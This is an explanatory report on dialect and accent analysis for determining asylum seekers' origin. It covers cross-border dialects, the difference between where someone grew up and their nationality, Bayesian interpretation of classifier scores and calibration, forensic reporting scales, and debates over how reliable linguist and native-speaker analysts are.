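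Alsudais and colleagues repeated the comparison with tweets from 100 provinces. Sixty cross-border pairs scored above the same-country average, but 50 of those pairs involved one of three provinces, which suggests that the tweets from those provinces are unusual. Differences in subject matter can also affect comparisons of text. *Bulbul* (2026), which describes a collection of Arabic from 11 countries, attributes a low similarity between Syrian and Palestinian to an imbalance in subject matter. MADAR avoids this problem because it has the same sentences for every city.

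*Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2025) analyses judgements of 978 dialect tweets by 33 people, three from each of 11 countries. They judged whether a speaker of their own country's dialect could have written each tweet. Judges from more than one of five broad regions accepted 56% of the tweets, and judges from all five accepted 12%.

Longer tweets fitted somewhat fewer countries, but the correlation was only −0.28. Tweets that departed further from the standard language also fitted fewer countries, and that correlation was stronger, at −0.52. If the same is true of speech, one minute of gossip may be better evidence of a person's country than ten minutes of careful, formal talk.

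### How many countries one label covers

Developers can avoid some of this confusion by using broader labels. These are easier to get right, but each covers several countries, and developers disagree about which. The table compares a grouping that Keleg and colleagues give as an example with the labels in *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition* (2024):

| Label | Keleg and colleagues | *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition* |
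|---|---|---|
| Levantine | 4: Syria, Lebanon, Jordan, Palestine | 4: the same |
| Gulf | 6: Saudi Arabia, Oman, Qatar, Bahrain, UAE, Iraq | 7: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, UAE, Oman, Qatar, Iraq, Yemen |
| Maghreb or North African | 5: Morocco, Tunisia, Algeria, Mauritania, Libya | 6: Egypt, Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania, Sudan |
| Nile Basin | 2: Egypt, Sudan | no such label |
| Gulf of Aden | 3: Yemen, Djibouti, Somalia | no such label |

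Yemenis count as Gulf speakers in one scheme but not in the other. Native speakers of Levantine Arabic also live in Israel and southern Turkey, which are not among the four countries grouped as Levantine.

A country can also contain several dialect groups. Most people in western Syria speak Levantine Arabic, but many in the north-east speak Mesopotamian Arabic, which includes Iraqi Arabic. If a classifier labels a woman from Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria "Iraqi", it may have recognised her dialect correctly. The label would also fit the speech of an Iranian citizen from Khuzestan's Arab community, whose dialect belongs with those of southern Iraq.

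Persian is an official language in both Iran, where it is called Farsi, and Afghanistan, where it is called Dari. Newsreaders in Tehran and Kabul are easy to tell apart, but everyday speech in Herat, in western Afghanistan, has much in common with that of eastern Iran. Germany's asylum office extended its dialect software to Farsi, Dari and Pashto. The computational linguist Mark Liberman, who directs the American centre that supplied most of the training data, called the idea of drawing clear lines between the three "probably pretty much hopeless", according to AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*.

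Liberman stressed that he was no expert on these languages, and he was probably too pessimistic about Pashto. Pashto is a separate language that Persian speakers cannot understand without learning it, so software should be able to recognise it. But recognising Pashto doesn't show which country the speaker is from, because Pashto speakers live in both Afghanistan and Pakistan, with more in Pakistan.

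### Region, nationality and ethnic group

The region where someone grew up often matches their nationality and ethnic group, but identifying the region from their accent doesn't establish the other two. Many states pass nationality from parent to child wherever the child is born, and a family can move without changing its ethnic group.

A girl born in Tehran to Afghan refugees will usually grow up sounding like her Iranian classmates. She is usually an Afghan citizen, and she may be Hazara, Tajik or Pashtun. A classifier that labels her speech "Iranian" is right about where she grew up, but an official who reads the label as a nationality might conclude that she is lying about being Afghan.

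Some people have no nationality, such as the Bidoon of Kuwait, many of whom come from families that have lived there for generations. A Bidoon man's dialect could be correctly labeled "Kuwaiti" even though he is not a Kuwaiti national.

The Kurds are stateless in the sense that they have no state of their own. Melbourne Asia Review's *A stateless language* describes them as one of the world's largest stateless nations, with between 36 and 46 million people across Iran, Iraq, Turkey and Syria. Most Kurds are citizens of the country they live in, though Syria took citizenship away from many of its Kurds after a census in 1962. Kurdish speech alone therefore doesn't show which passport someone holds, if any.

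Members of a minority often speak the majority's variety. Many Kurds in Damascus grew up speaking the city's Arabic, and a recording of one of them may contain no trace of Kurdish. *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP* (Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes, 2020) describes a more complicated case from the Netherlands. An asylum seeker called herself an Assyrian Christian and said she had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji. Assyrians traditionally speak a form of Aramaic.

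A report for the Dutch government found non-native features in the woman's Kurmanji and concluded that she did not come from Syria. A second expert found her speech consistent with Syria, assuming she had learned Kurmanji after Assyrian. Hoskin and colleagues object that this explanation was speculative and did not appear in her original account. Neither report could establish whether she was Assyrian, because a family can keep its religion and identity for generations after giving up its language.

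In some places, neighbours from different groups do sound different. In Bahrain, Sunni Arabs and the Baharna, a Shia community, have distinct dialects. In Baghdad, Muslims traditionally said *gilit* for "I said", while Jews and Christians said *qeltu*. An accent can be good evidence of a person's community in such places, and recordings are more sensitive because they may reveal the speaker's religion.

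### "Arab accent" and "Indian accent"

"Arab accent" can mean the English of someone whose first language is Arabic, any accent within Arabic itself, or the voice of someone the listener takes for an Arab. A Kurd who grew up speaking Arabic in Damascus may have an "Arab accent" in English without being an Arab, and an Arab American who grew up speaking English in Detroit may sound like other people from Detroit.

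"Indian accent" is just as vague. A Tamil speaker from Chennai and a Punjabi speaker from Amritsar speak noticeably different English, and the Punjabi speaker may sound more like someone from Lahore, about 50 kilometres away in Pakistan. Some Indians speak English from early childhood, so an Indian accent does not always mean that English is the speaker's second language. A woman of Indian descent from Leicester may never have been to India, but she may share some pronunciations with other British Asians in the city. If a classifier labels her "Indian" because of those pronunciations, it has at most detected her community.

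Listeners' ideas about race can also affect what they hear. In an experiment Donald Rubin published in 1992, American students listened to a recorded lecture while looking at a photograph of the supposed speaker. They understood less when the photograph showed an Asian woman than when it showed a white woman, although the recorded voice had no foreign accent. People who label accents while watching a video could be influenced in the same way, so they should be given only the audio.

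An accent can also lead listeners to discriminate by race. The linguist John Baugh and two colleagues had one man phone Californian landlords about flats, using three varieties of English. In Woodside, a mostly white town, 70% of the calls in standard American English got a favourable response, against 29% in African American English and 22% in Chicano English. Sorting callers by accent can therefore sort them roughly by race, even if the labels don't include race.

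### Who bears the errors

People from border areas are especially likely to be assigned to the wrong country. In *Duly verified?*, Matras (2018) examined 50 reports that a Swedish company, Verified, wrote for the British Home Office about people who said they were from Syria. Half concerned Kurmanji speakers. In almost all of those, the company compared the applicant's claim with a single alternative, "south-eastern Kurmanji". That label covers the dialects of Duhok province in Iraq and neighbouring Hakkari in Turkey, but the Home Office always took it to mean Iraq. The published description that the company relied on was based on the speech of one man from Turkey.

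Every Kurmanji report used a pair of word forms such as *xwarin* and *xarin*, which both mean "food", and treated the form without the w as a sign of south-eastern Kurmanji. Matras compared 13 places in his database and found *xarin* in four of the eight in Syria and two of the five in Iraq. The company's analyst, a Syrian from Kobane, used both forms in one sentence.

One applicant's family had moved to Qamishli from Derik, near the Iraqi border. The company attributed the Derik features in his speech to south-eastern Kurmanji and concluded that he probably did not belong to the speech community of Qamishli.

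These 50 reports all concerned refused applicants whose lawyers had obtained a second opinion, so they can't be used to estimate how often such analyses go wrong. They show that speakers can be put at a disadvantage when their dialect is poorly documented. The company's published sources included no Kurmanji from Syria, and the company treated forms recorded in Iraq as if they did not occur there. A classifier can make the same mistake if its training data cover only one side of a border.

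Somalis face a similar problem, because many Kenyan citizens also speak Somali. The Institute of Race Relations' *Failed by Words* describes two Somalis who faced deportation to Kenya after language analysts identified it as their country of origin. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that judges should not rely heavily on the views of analysts from Sprakab, another Swedish company, which was the Home Office's main supplier before Verified.

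New reference recordings help only the people they represent. Hoskin and colleagues note that Matras's database had just three speakers of Syrian Arabic, and that 69% of its Kurmanji speakers had been to university. An elderly farmer might speak quite differently from a university-educated person from the same district. A program that must name one country would also have little to distinguish Yemeni writing, because only 11 of the tweets that the Yemeni judges in Keleg and colleagues' study accepted were unacceptable in every other region.

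A low average error rate can hide all this. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of 900 people from well-recorded cities wrong, and 40% of 100 people from border districts. Its overall error rate is 8.5%, but 40 of its 85 mistakes are about people from border districts, who make up a tenth of the people tested. These figures are invented, but an auditor could calculate the real ones if the test data recorded people's home districts as well as their countries.

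### Ruling a place out

Most of these difficulties arise in naming a country, but asylum authorities often need only to test a claim. Hoskin and colleagues call testing a claim "verification" and finding the most likely origin among all the possibilities "classification", which they consider harder in most circumstances. To doubt that a man grew up in Aleppo, an analyst needs to find features of speech that nearly everyone from Aleppo has and he lacks, but doesn't need to know where he did grow up.

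Some dialect contrasts are sharp enough to cast doubt on a claimed background. In his survey, Matras found a "Great Divide" between Kurmanji and Sorani, the Kurdish of much of north-eastern Iraq and western Iran. Sorani has the ending *-eke* for "the", lacks the Kurmanji word *ez* for "I", and has different words for "now", "here" and "child". Although a few features cross the divide, a claim to have grown up in a Kurmanji-speaking family in Kobane is doubtful if the person speaks only Sorani. The divide is much less useful for identifying a speaker's country, since Iraq and Iran each have speakers of both.

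Sharp contrasts can also help applicants. In another report, Verified took a man's use of the ending *-a* on feminine words as evidence that he came from Cairo, although he said he was from Aleppo. But he also said *madrase* for "school" and *sine* for "year", with an *-e* ending that the Cairo dialect does not have. He used *-a* in formal phrases and next to certain consonants, which is compatible with Aleppo. Matras therefore considered his speech consistent with Aleppo but not with Cairo.

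Loanwords can sometimes help distinguish speakers of the same dialect from different countries. When Matras's team asked Kurdish speakers to translate "I live", some in Turkey used a verb borrowed from Turkish, one in Kobane, Syria, used a verb from Arabic, and one in western Iran used a verb from Persian. But more than 90% of participants used a verb of Kurdish origin, so an analyst could not count on hearing a loanword.

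To rule a place out, an analyst needs good evidence that people there do not speak as the applicant does, which the reports on *xarin* lacked. Confirming a claim is also difficult, because speech that fits Aleppo may fit several other cities equally well. Hoskin and colleagues therefore argue that analysts should always ask how likely the same features would be if the claim were false. Even a sound exclusion applies only to where someone grew up, not to their nationality. For example, a Syrian citizen raised in Sulaymaniyah, in Iraq's Sorani-speaking area, would fail a test for the dialect of Kobane.

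## What a score means for one person

A report on a man who says he grew up in Aleppo might state that software with a recognition rate of 85% gave his speech a score of 80% for Egypt. Neither percentage is the probability that he is lying, though an official could easily read either one that way.

The recognition rate measures the software's accuracy in tests and doesn't describe this man. The 80% only compares Egypt with the other labels on the software's list. The official needs a third figure, the probability that this man's claim is false. That probability also depends on how many applicants make false claims and how often truthful people get a result that contradicts them.

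### Why most mismatches can come from truthful people

In an invented example, an asylum office uses software to check whether 1,000 applicants' accents match where they say they grew up. Of these applicants, 900 are telling the truth. The software reports a mismatch for 15% of the truthful applicants and 85% of the untruthful ones.

| | Mismatch | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 135 | 765 | 900 |
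| Untruthful | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| All | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The software is right about 850 of the 1,000 people, so a vendor could fairly advertise it as 85% accurate. Yet 135 of the 220 people with a mismatch, or 61%, told the truth. Truthful applicants outnumber untruthful ones nine to one, so even a fairly low error rate among them produces more mismatches than the false claims do. A match is more reliable than a mismatch, since only 15 of the 780 people who got one, about 2%, were untruthful.

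The share of untruthful people before any test, here 10%, is the base rate. The same calculation works without counting people if the official knows the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another:

LR = P(mismatch if the claim is false) / P(mismatch if the claim is true) = 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The odds that a claim was false were 1 to 9, and 5.7 × 1/9 is about 0.63. As a probability, that is 0.63/1.63, or 39%, the same as 85 out of 220. The mismatch makes a false claim almost four times as probable as before, but the person is still more likely than not to be telling the truth.

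The 15% error rate is an average over all truthful applicants, and for those who have moved it might be 40%. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 0.85 / 0.40, or 2.1, and the probability that the claim is false would fall to 19%. Karim, the invented man who left Aleppo for Cairo at seven, is in this group. An official who knew only the average error rate would put the probability that he was lying at 39%, about twice what it should be.

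The base rate matters just as much:

| Share of false claims before the test | After a mismatch, LR 5.7 | After a mismatch, LR 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 39% | 19% |
| 30% | 71% | 48% |
| 50% | 85% | 68% |

Nobody knows the base rate of false claims. An office cannot simply take it from its own refusals, because some of those may rest on earlier language tests. Applicants whom officials send for testing because something seemed wrong are probably untruthful more often than applicants in general. Other evidence about the person should also change the starting odds, so someone with a genuine school certificate from Aleppo starts with much lower odds of being untruthful than the average applicant. An official can still try several plausible starting odds and see whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

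### When a score can be read as a probability

The example used only two results, match and mismatch. Classifiers give finer scores, and 99% for Egypt should be stronger evidence than 55%. Finding out how much stronger requires checking the scores against where the speakers actually grew up. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the recordings it scores at 80% for Egypt come from people who grew up there. A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it always gives its first choice 99% but is right 85% of the time.

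Engineers can often repair this with a simple correction, which they fit on labelled recordings kept out of the original training. *Multi-source Domain Adaptation for Text-independent Forensic Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses a common one for software that compares voices:

s′ = w₀ + w₁s

Here s is the logarithm of the software's raw likelihood ratio, w₁ scales all the scores, and w₀ moves them up or down. If the software is overconfident, w₁ will be below 1. For example, if w₁ is 0.5 and w₀ is zero, a raw likelihood ratio of 55 shrinks to about 7.

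A standard measure of the result is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) where the hypothesis is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) where it is false]

A lower cost is better, and a system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a cost of 1. Confident mistakes raise the cost more than cautious ones. A ratio of 1,000 in favour of a false hypothesis adds about 10 to the sum used to calculate the second average, while a ratio of 2 adds only 1.6.

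### Correcting for how common each group is

A classifier's scores also reflect how common each label was in its training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that the scores are no longer valid when the labels' real shares differ from those in the training data. According to *Shift Happens*, the software then usually overestimates some labels and underestimates others.

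If the real shares are known, the correction is easy. Each score pᵢ is multiplied by the label's real share πᵢ′ and divided by its training share πᵢ, and the results are scaled to add up to one:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ(πᵢ′/πᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ′/πⱼ)

A program trained on equal amounts of Gulf and Iraqi Arabic might give a recording 0.60 for Gulf and 0.40 for Iraqi. If Iraqi speakers are nine times as common as Gulf speakers among the people it is used on, the scores become 0.60 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 for Gulf and 0.40 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72 for Iraqi, or 14% and 86% when scaled to add up to 100%. The sounds still favour Gulf by a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, but that is too weak to outweigh odds of nine to one in favour of Iraqi.

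When nobody knows the real shares, a method by Saerens and colleagues can estimate them from the new recordings. The method, based on the EM algorithm, starts with the training shares, uses them to correct every score, and averages the corrected scores to get new estimates. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimates settle. In their experiments, the corrected classifier was always more accurate than the original when the shares had changed.

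The correction assumes that each group still sounds as it did in training and only the group sizes have changed. It also causes the program to mislabel more speakers from the smaller group, even as it makes fewer mistakes overall. In the example, a recording now needs a raw Gulf score above 90% to be labeled Gulf. For a decision about one person, it is safer to report the likelihood ratio of 1.5 and let the official account for the base rate. An official given the corrected score may recall that most applicants from the area are Iraqi and count that fact a second time.

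### New recordings and missing labels

Calibration holds only for recordings like those used to set it, so it can fail under domain shift. The NADI baseline's accuracy fell from 81% to 29% on new recordings. If a well-calibrated system's accuracy dropped that much while its scores stayed the same, the scores would be more than 50 percentage points too high on average.

In speaker recognition, small differences in the data can make scores unreliable. *The HCCL System for the NIST SRE21* (2022) describes a team that calibrated its scores separately for men and women. The calibration failed on the contest's test data, mainly because the recordings used to set it included too few comparisons between men. Dropping the separate calibration removed much of the problem. *Tackling the Score Shift in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification by Exploiting Language Information* (2021) reports that a system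 for comparing voices underestimated their similarity when the two recordings were in different languages.

Recalibrating a program for a new setting helps if the recordings used come from that setting. *Attentive Temporal Pooling for Conformer-based Streaming Language Identification in Long-form Speech* (2022) adjusted a program for 65 languages to two different kinds of speech. Each adjustment improved accuracy on the speech it was made for, but using the settings for one kind on the other made results worse. An asylum office would therefore need labelled recordings of its own interviews to calibrate the program as well as to test it.

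Recalibration cannot add a "none of these" option to a fixed list of labels, because both corrections only redistribute 100% among the labels already there. If the list has no label for Syria, a score of 80% for Egypt cannot be used to test a speaker's claim to come from Aleppo.

### Thresholds and inconclusive results

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a mismatch. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer truthful people but misses more false claims, so the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If an office considers it ten times as bad to disbelieve a truthful applicant as to believe an untruthful one, it should act against a claim only when the odds that it is false exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If 10% of claims are false, exceeding those odds takes a likelihood ratio above 90, compared with the 5.7 that the software in the example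 provided.

An office can also use two thresholds and treat everything between them as inconclusive. The same 1,000 applicants might then divide like this:

| | Mismatch | Inconclusive | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 45 | 270 | 585 |
| Untruthful | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The number of truthful people with a mismatch has fallen from 135 to 45, and their share of all mismatches has fallen from 61% to 43%. But the software also detects 25 fewer false claims and gives no result for 300 people. The office has to spend time and money examining their cases another way, and those people may wait longer for a decision.

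An inconclusive result is equally common among truthful and untruthful people here, at 30%, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's view of whether a person is truthful. If officials treated it as a sign of evasion, they would suspect 270 truthful people without good reason. People with mixed speech would probably be overrepresented among them.

Abstaining when the scores are close together prevents some wrong answers, but an unfamiliar microphone, or the lack of a label for the place where the speaker grew up, can produce a very high score for the wrong place.

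### How forensic scientists state the strength of voice evidence

Experts who compare voices for criminal courts have argued over these problems for decades. Most specialists in forensic statistics now want experts to give a likelihood ratio and leave the base rate, along with all the other evidence, to the court. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes an effort to get nearly sixty European laboratories to adopt this approach, which the institute had used since 2010.

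The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for criminal cases in England and Wales, warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of reading a likelihood ratio as the odds that a hypothesis is true. If a mismatch is 5.7 times as probable when a speaker's claim is false as when it is true, that does not make the claim 5.7 times as likely to be false as true. Reading the ratio that way would give an 85% probability that the claim is false, but the correct figure in the first example was 39%.

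*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers on how people understand such statements. In one experiment, 17% of participants gave answers that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy, and 13% did so after an explanation of likelihood ratios. Far more people made the opposite mistake of giving strong evidence too little weight. Participants often changed their odds by a factor of less than ten when told that a finding was a million times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

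Many experts use words instead of numbers. On the Regulator's scale, a likelihood ratio between about 3 and 10 means that the observations are "slightly more probable" under one hypothesis, while one between about 1 and 3 does not help to decide between them. The 5.7 in the example would count as slight support for the claim being false, and the 2.1 for people who have moved would normally count as no help. On a scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce, weak support starts at 2, so 2.1 would just qualify.

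People can misread "weak support" for a claim as evidence against it. In a 2014 experiment covered by Morrison and colleagues, 64% of participants made this mistake when they read that evidence gave "weak or limited" support to a hypothesis. The share was 32% when they saw the phrase together with the whole scale, and 13% when they saw a number. An official could make the same mistake with a report that finds weak support for an applicant's claimed origin.

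"Consistent with" is worse still, because it doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. If a set of features occurs in 90% of people from Aleppo, 80% of people from Idlib and 5% of people from Cairo, it favours Aleppo over Cairo by a ratio of 18 but over Idlib by only 1.1, so an analyst has to state which alternative they considered. In 2018 a court in The Hague dismissed a report because the expert had checked only whether some applicants' speech fitted their own account, since other explanations are always possible. Hoskin and colleagues, who describe the case, make the same criticism of Verified, the Home Office's supplier, because it formulated an alternative only after finding a claim implausible.

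They also object to experts choosing their own wording for conclusions. One expert's reports for asylum seekers ranged from "I am absolutely sure" to "fairly convincing", and a judge could not tell how many grades lay between them. A fixed scale, printed in full, would solve that. They think the expert should judge only how far the speech supports the claimed place of socialisation, and leave the applicant's general credibility to the authority deciding the case.

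Sometimes the expert should give no opinion. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, recommend that an expert stop the evaluation if they cannot obtain test results from sufficiently similar speakers and recordings. This advice is for experts using software that outputs numerical likelihood ratios. For experts who work by ear and by measuring sounds, Kirchhübel and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, reject the idea that there is only one acceptable way to show that a method works, and propose testing the experts' own competence. The disagreement is about how to test a method, and a tribunal would learn more from either kind of test than from an untested score.

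### Several doubts with one cause

Officials usually have more than one reason to doubt an applicant. Suppose an interpreter thinks that Karim sounds Egyptian and the software then reports a mismatch. These may not be separate pieces of evidence, since both are based on his accent. Treating them as separate means multiplying their likelihood ratios. If the interpreter has the same error rates as the software in the first example, this gives 5.7 × 5.7, or about 32, and raises the probability of a false claim from 10% to 78%.

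That multiplication is valid only if, among truthful people and among untruthful people alike, the interpreter's opinion has no bearing on what the software will report. But both are reacting to the same Cairo pronunciations. The correct calculation is

LR(both) = LR(interpreter) × P(mismatch if false, given the interpreter's doubt) / P(mismatch if true, given the interpreter's doubt)

If the software reports a mismatch whenever the interpreter has doubts, the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 39%. The Forensic Science Regulator calls the mistake of treating such a result as further evidence "double-counting". Running a second program on the same recording risks the same mistake, particularly if its makers trained it on the same collection.

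If an office tests only applicants whose speech struck an interviewer as odd, the interviewer's doubt has already raised the base rate of false claims in the group tested, so the office should not count that doubt again after the test. Truthful applicants in that group are also more likely than other truthful applicants to have mixed speech, so the software will wrongly flag a larger share of them than its average error rate suggests.

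Other doubts about a person's story can have the same cause as their accent. Karim may be unable to name the streets around his old home in Aleppo, and an official might hold that against him in addition to his Egyptian vowels. Leaving Aleppo at seven would explain both. Not knowing the streets strengthens the case against him only if it is more common among people with Egyptian accents who falsely claim to be from Aleppo than among truthful people who left as small children. A Cairo school register listing him would be more useful, because it could confirm when he arrived without relying on how he speaks.

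## How human analysts judge origin from speech

Governments have used language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) since 1993, and for more than two decades human analysts did all of it. Wilson (2016), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, counted five established agencies. Two were government units, Lingua in Switzerland and the language office of the Dutch immigration service. The other three were companies: De Taalstudio in the Netherlands, and Sprakab and Verified in Sweden.

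### From the interview to the report

The Home Office's *Language analysis* (2026) describes Britain's procedure, which is fairly typical. An officer who doubts an applicant's origin books an interview with The Big Word, a private company. The booking form gives the origin to be tested but not the applicant's name. The officer calls the analyst on Microsoft Teams, introduces the applicant by reference number and lets them talk, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. The company records the conversation. Applicants should not mention their family or their reasons for seeking asylum.

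The analyst has to hear the right sounds and words in that time. Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019), in *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*, want interviewers who can put a speaker at ease and steer the talk towards features that separate the possible origins. An analyst might ask Karim, the invented man who left Aleppo at seven, about a visit to the doctor in the hope of hearing how he says "tongue". A bad recording can make the analysis worthless. Norway's Directorate of Immigration does not accept a recording as a valid basis for analysis if it fails the directorate's requirements.

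The analyst then examines the pronunciation, word forms, sentence structure and vocabulary in the recording and compares them with what is known about speech in the claimed place. Few linguists are good at analysing all four. The Home Office normally gets a preliminary opinion within half an hour of the interview. The full report follows within three working days if the speech fits the claim and five if it does not. Foulkes and colleagues, who do similar work for criminal cases, usually need one or two days for a single recording and question how much an analyst can check in less time.

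In the British report, the analyst rates how well the speech fits the claimed origin on a five-step scale: "highly likely aligns", "likely aligns", "can neither confirm nor refute", "unlikely aligns" and "highly unlikely aligns". The analyst considers an alternative origin only after deciding against the claimed one. Hoskin and colleagues criticised Verified for working in this order. A favourable report may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the analyst has not considered whether the speech fits another origin as well.

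### The 2004 guidelines

The best-known standards for this work are the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), which 19 linguists signed after ten months of discussion by email. Their main point is that language analysis cannot reliably determine nationality or citizenship, which are political or bureaucratic facts with no necessary connection to speech. People's speech is closely connected to where they were socialised, so a linguist can sometimes draw a reasonable conclusion about the country of socialisation. The government has to decide on nationality, using other evidence as well.

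Analysts may not be able to identify even the country of socialisation when a dialect is spoken on both sides of a border. The guidelines give the example of the Hazaras, who speak the same variety of Dari in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In such cases the analyst should be able to name in advance the features that distinguish the two sides, get the speaker to produce them without prompting a particular answer, and accept that language can't settle the question if none exist. Verified's use of *xarin* for "food" as a sign of Iraqi Kurdish would have failed this test, because people say it on both sides of the border.

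Many people use two or more language varieties every day and may not think of them as separate. An applicant from Sierra Leone who is told to speak only Krio in the interview may be unable to, because Krio, the country's English-based creole, has no sharp boundary with the local English. Applicants also adapt their speech to an interpreter who speaks the standard language. If a recording is too short or poor, the linguist should ask for a better one or decline to do the analysis.

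The signatories wanted analysts to state conclusions in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely", never in figures such as "95% certain", because they thought this kind of analysis does not lend itself to statistics. Specialists in forensic statistics would also object to "95% certain", but they would replace it with a likelihood ratio. Experiments have shown that people can badly misread words such as "likely".

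Eleven professional associations of linguists have endorsed the guidelines. Wilson criticises them for setting no minimum length for a recording and giving officials little help in judging a report. Wilson also found no evidence that 11 of the 19 signatories had direct experience of LADO. Two others worked for De Taalstudio, which specialised in second opinions on other analysts' reports, and none represented the Dutch immigration service or the Swedish companies. These criticisms matter more for the guidelines' most disputed demand, that only qualified linguists should do the analysis, than for the argument about nationality, which they do not weaken.

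### Linguists and native speakers

The guidelines define a qualified linguist as someone with up-to-date expertise in both linguistics and the language concerned, including how it differs from neighbouring languages. They suggest evidence of this expertise such as higher degrees and peer-reviewed publications. Speaking a language natively is not enough, because native speakers may be unable to explain how they use it.

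Lingua and De Taalstudio mostly follow this model. Sprakab, Verified and the Dutch immigration service instead paired a native speaker with a supervising linguist, who might not know the language. Tina Cambier-Langeveld, a linguist at the Dutch service, became the main defender of this arrangement. For many of the languages that matter in asylum cases, it is hard to find a trained linguist who is also a native speaker, and published descriptions are limited. Foulkes and colleagues make a similar argument from their criminal cases. Nobody has documented how the English of people from Sylhet, in north-eastern Bangladesh, differs from that of other Bengali speakers, but ordinary Bangladeshis may be able to hear the difference.

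The critics include Diana Eades, Helen Fraser and Peter Patrick, who all signed the guidelines. Fraser reviewed studies of how well ordinary people place accents and found none in which they came close to the reliability a court would need. The phonetician Sylvia Moosmüller replied that Fraser had not shown that linguists do any better. Fraser and Maaike Verrips, De Taalstudio's founder, also doubted the supervision, because a linguist who doesn't know the language may approve whatever the native speaker reports.

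A supervisor who doesn't know the language can still check an analyst's work in detail, though this takes a lot of time. In 2006 Ghana's attorney general asked Foulkes and French to analyse a recording of five men who were allegedly discussing a drug shipment, mostly in the Ghanaian language Twi. A Ghanaian linguist wrote the first transcript. The British phoneticians, who knew no Twi, then went through it with him and questioned every syllable that seemed to be missing from either the transcript or the recording. In one place he had written "hundred thousand" where they heard "five hundred thousand". An hour of tape took the team about 200 hours.

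The two sides have since moved closer. In 2009 the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics recognised both arrangements, provided that native speakers are trained and work under a linguist's guidance. Patrick wrote in 2012 that the question was how to use native speakers' knowledge, not whether to use it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about training and proof. The critics want independent tests with published results, which are rare. Wilson designed one and proposed it to five agencies, but had to abandon it because too few would cooperate.

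### Testing the analysts

An amnesty in the Netherlands provided an unusual check. In 2007 the Dutch parliament let a group of refused asylum seekers stay, and some then revealed identities different from the ones they had first claimed. The immigration service could compare 124 of its old language reports with what it now knew. Cambier-Langeveld published the eight cases in which an outside expert had also written a report, usually to challenge the service's conclusion. Wilson summarises them:

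| Claimed origin | Established origin | Immigration service | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Nigeria | Nigeria | Plausibly Sudan |
| Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Possibly Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
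| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Almost certainly Azerbaijan |
| Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Iraq | Possibly Saudi Arabia |

The service's teams of native speakers and linguists rejected all eight false claims. The outside experts rejected only one, and the person who did so was the only native speaker among them.

This result is weaker evidence for native speakers than it looks, because all eight claims were false. An office that rejected every claim would also have scored eight out of eight. As Verrips objected, the cases include no truthful applicants, so they can't show how often the service wrongly disbelieved people. The full set of 124 included true claims and would be a much better test.

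Fraser argued in *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis* (2011) that the experts who wrote the eight outside reports did not meet the guidelines' requirements. One was described only as a professor of Armenian studies. Cambier-Langeveld answered that all of them had training in linguistics, and that one, who wrote two of the reports, had played a key part in drafting the guidelines. The cases show that an academic post does not guarantee a sound report. Some of the outside experts wrote phrases like "I regret to say", which suggests they hoped for a particular answer.

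Wilson ran a controlled experiment in 2009 and published revised results with Paul Foulkes in 2011. In an online test, 42 people heard seven speakers of English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria, and judged whether each was speaking Ghanaian English. They answered on a five-step scale from "highly probable" to "highly unlikely", with "unsure" in the middle. One group consisted of Ghanaians with no training in linguistics. The others were phoneticians, British linguistics students and practising LADO analysts, and all of these groups received three pages on how Ghanaians pronounce English.

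When "unsure" answers are excluded, the Ghanaians were right 86% of the time and the phoneticians 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students were right 68% of the time and the LADO analysts 55%. Someone who answered "Ghanaian" every time would have been right 71% of the time. All four groups were more likely to accept a Nigerian as Ghanaian than to reject a Ghanaian. In an asylum case, accepting a Nigerian as Ghanaian would mean believing a false claim. Confidence did not predict accuracy, and the Ghanaians were the most likely to choose the most confident answers.

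The test conditions make the analysts' low score less damning. None of them specialised in Ghanaian English, and they could not consult a native speaker, as some analysts would in a real case. They had short fixed clips instead of an interview, and some may have lacked the phonetic training to use the three pages. The test therefore shows that working in LADO does not by itself make someone good at placing an unfamiliar accent, but it does not measure how accurate an agency's ordinary reports are.

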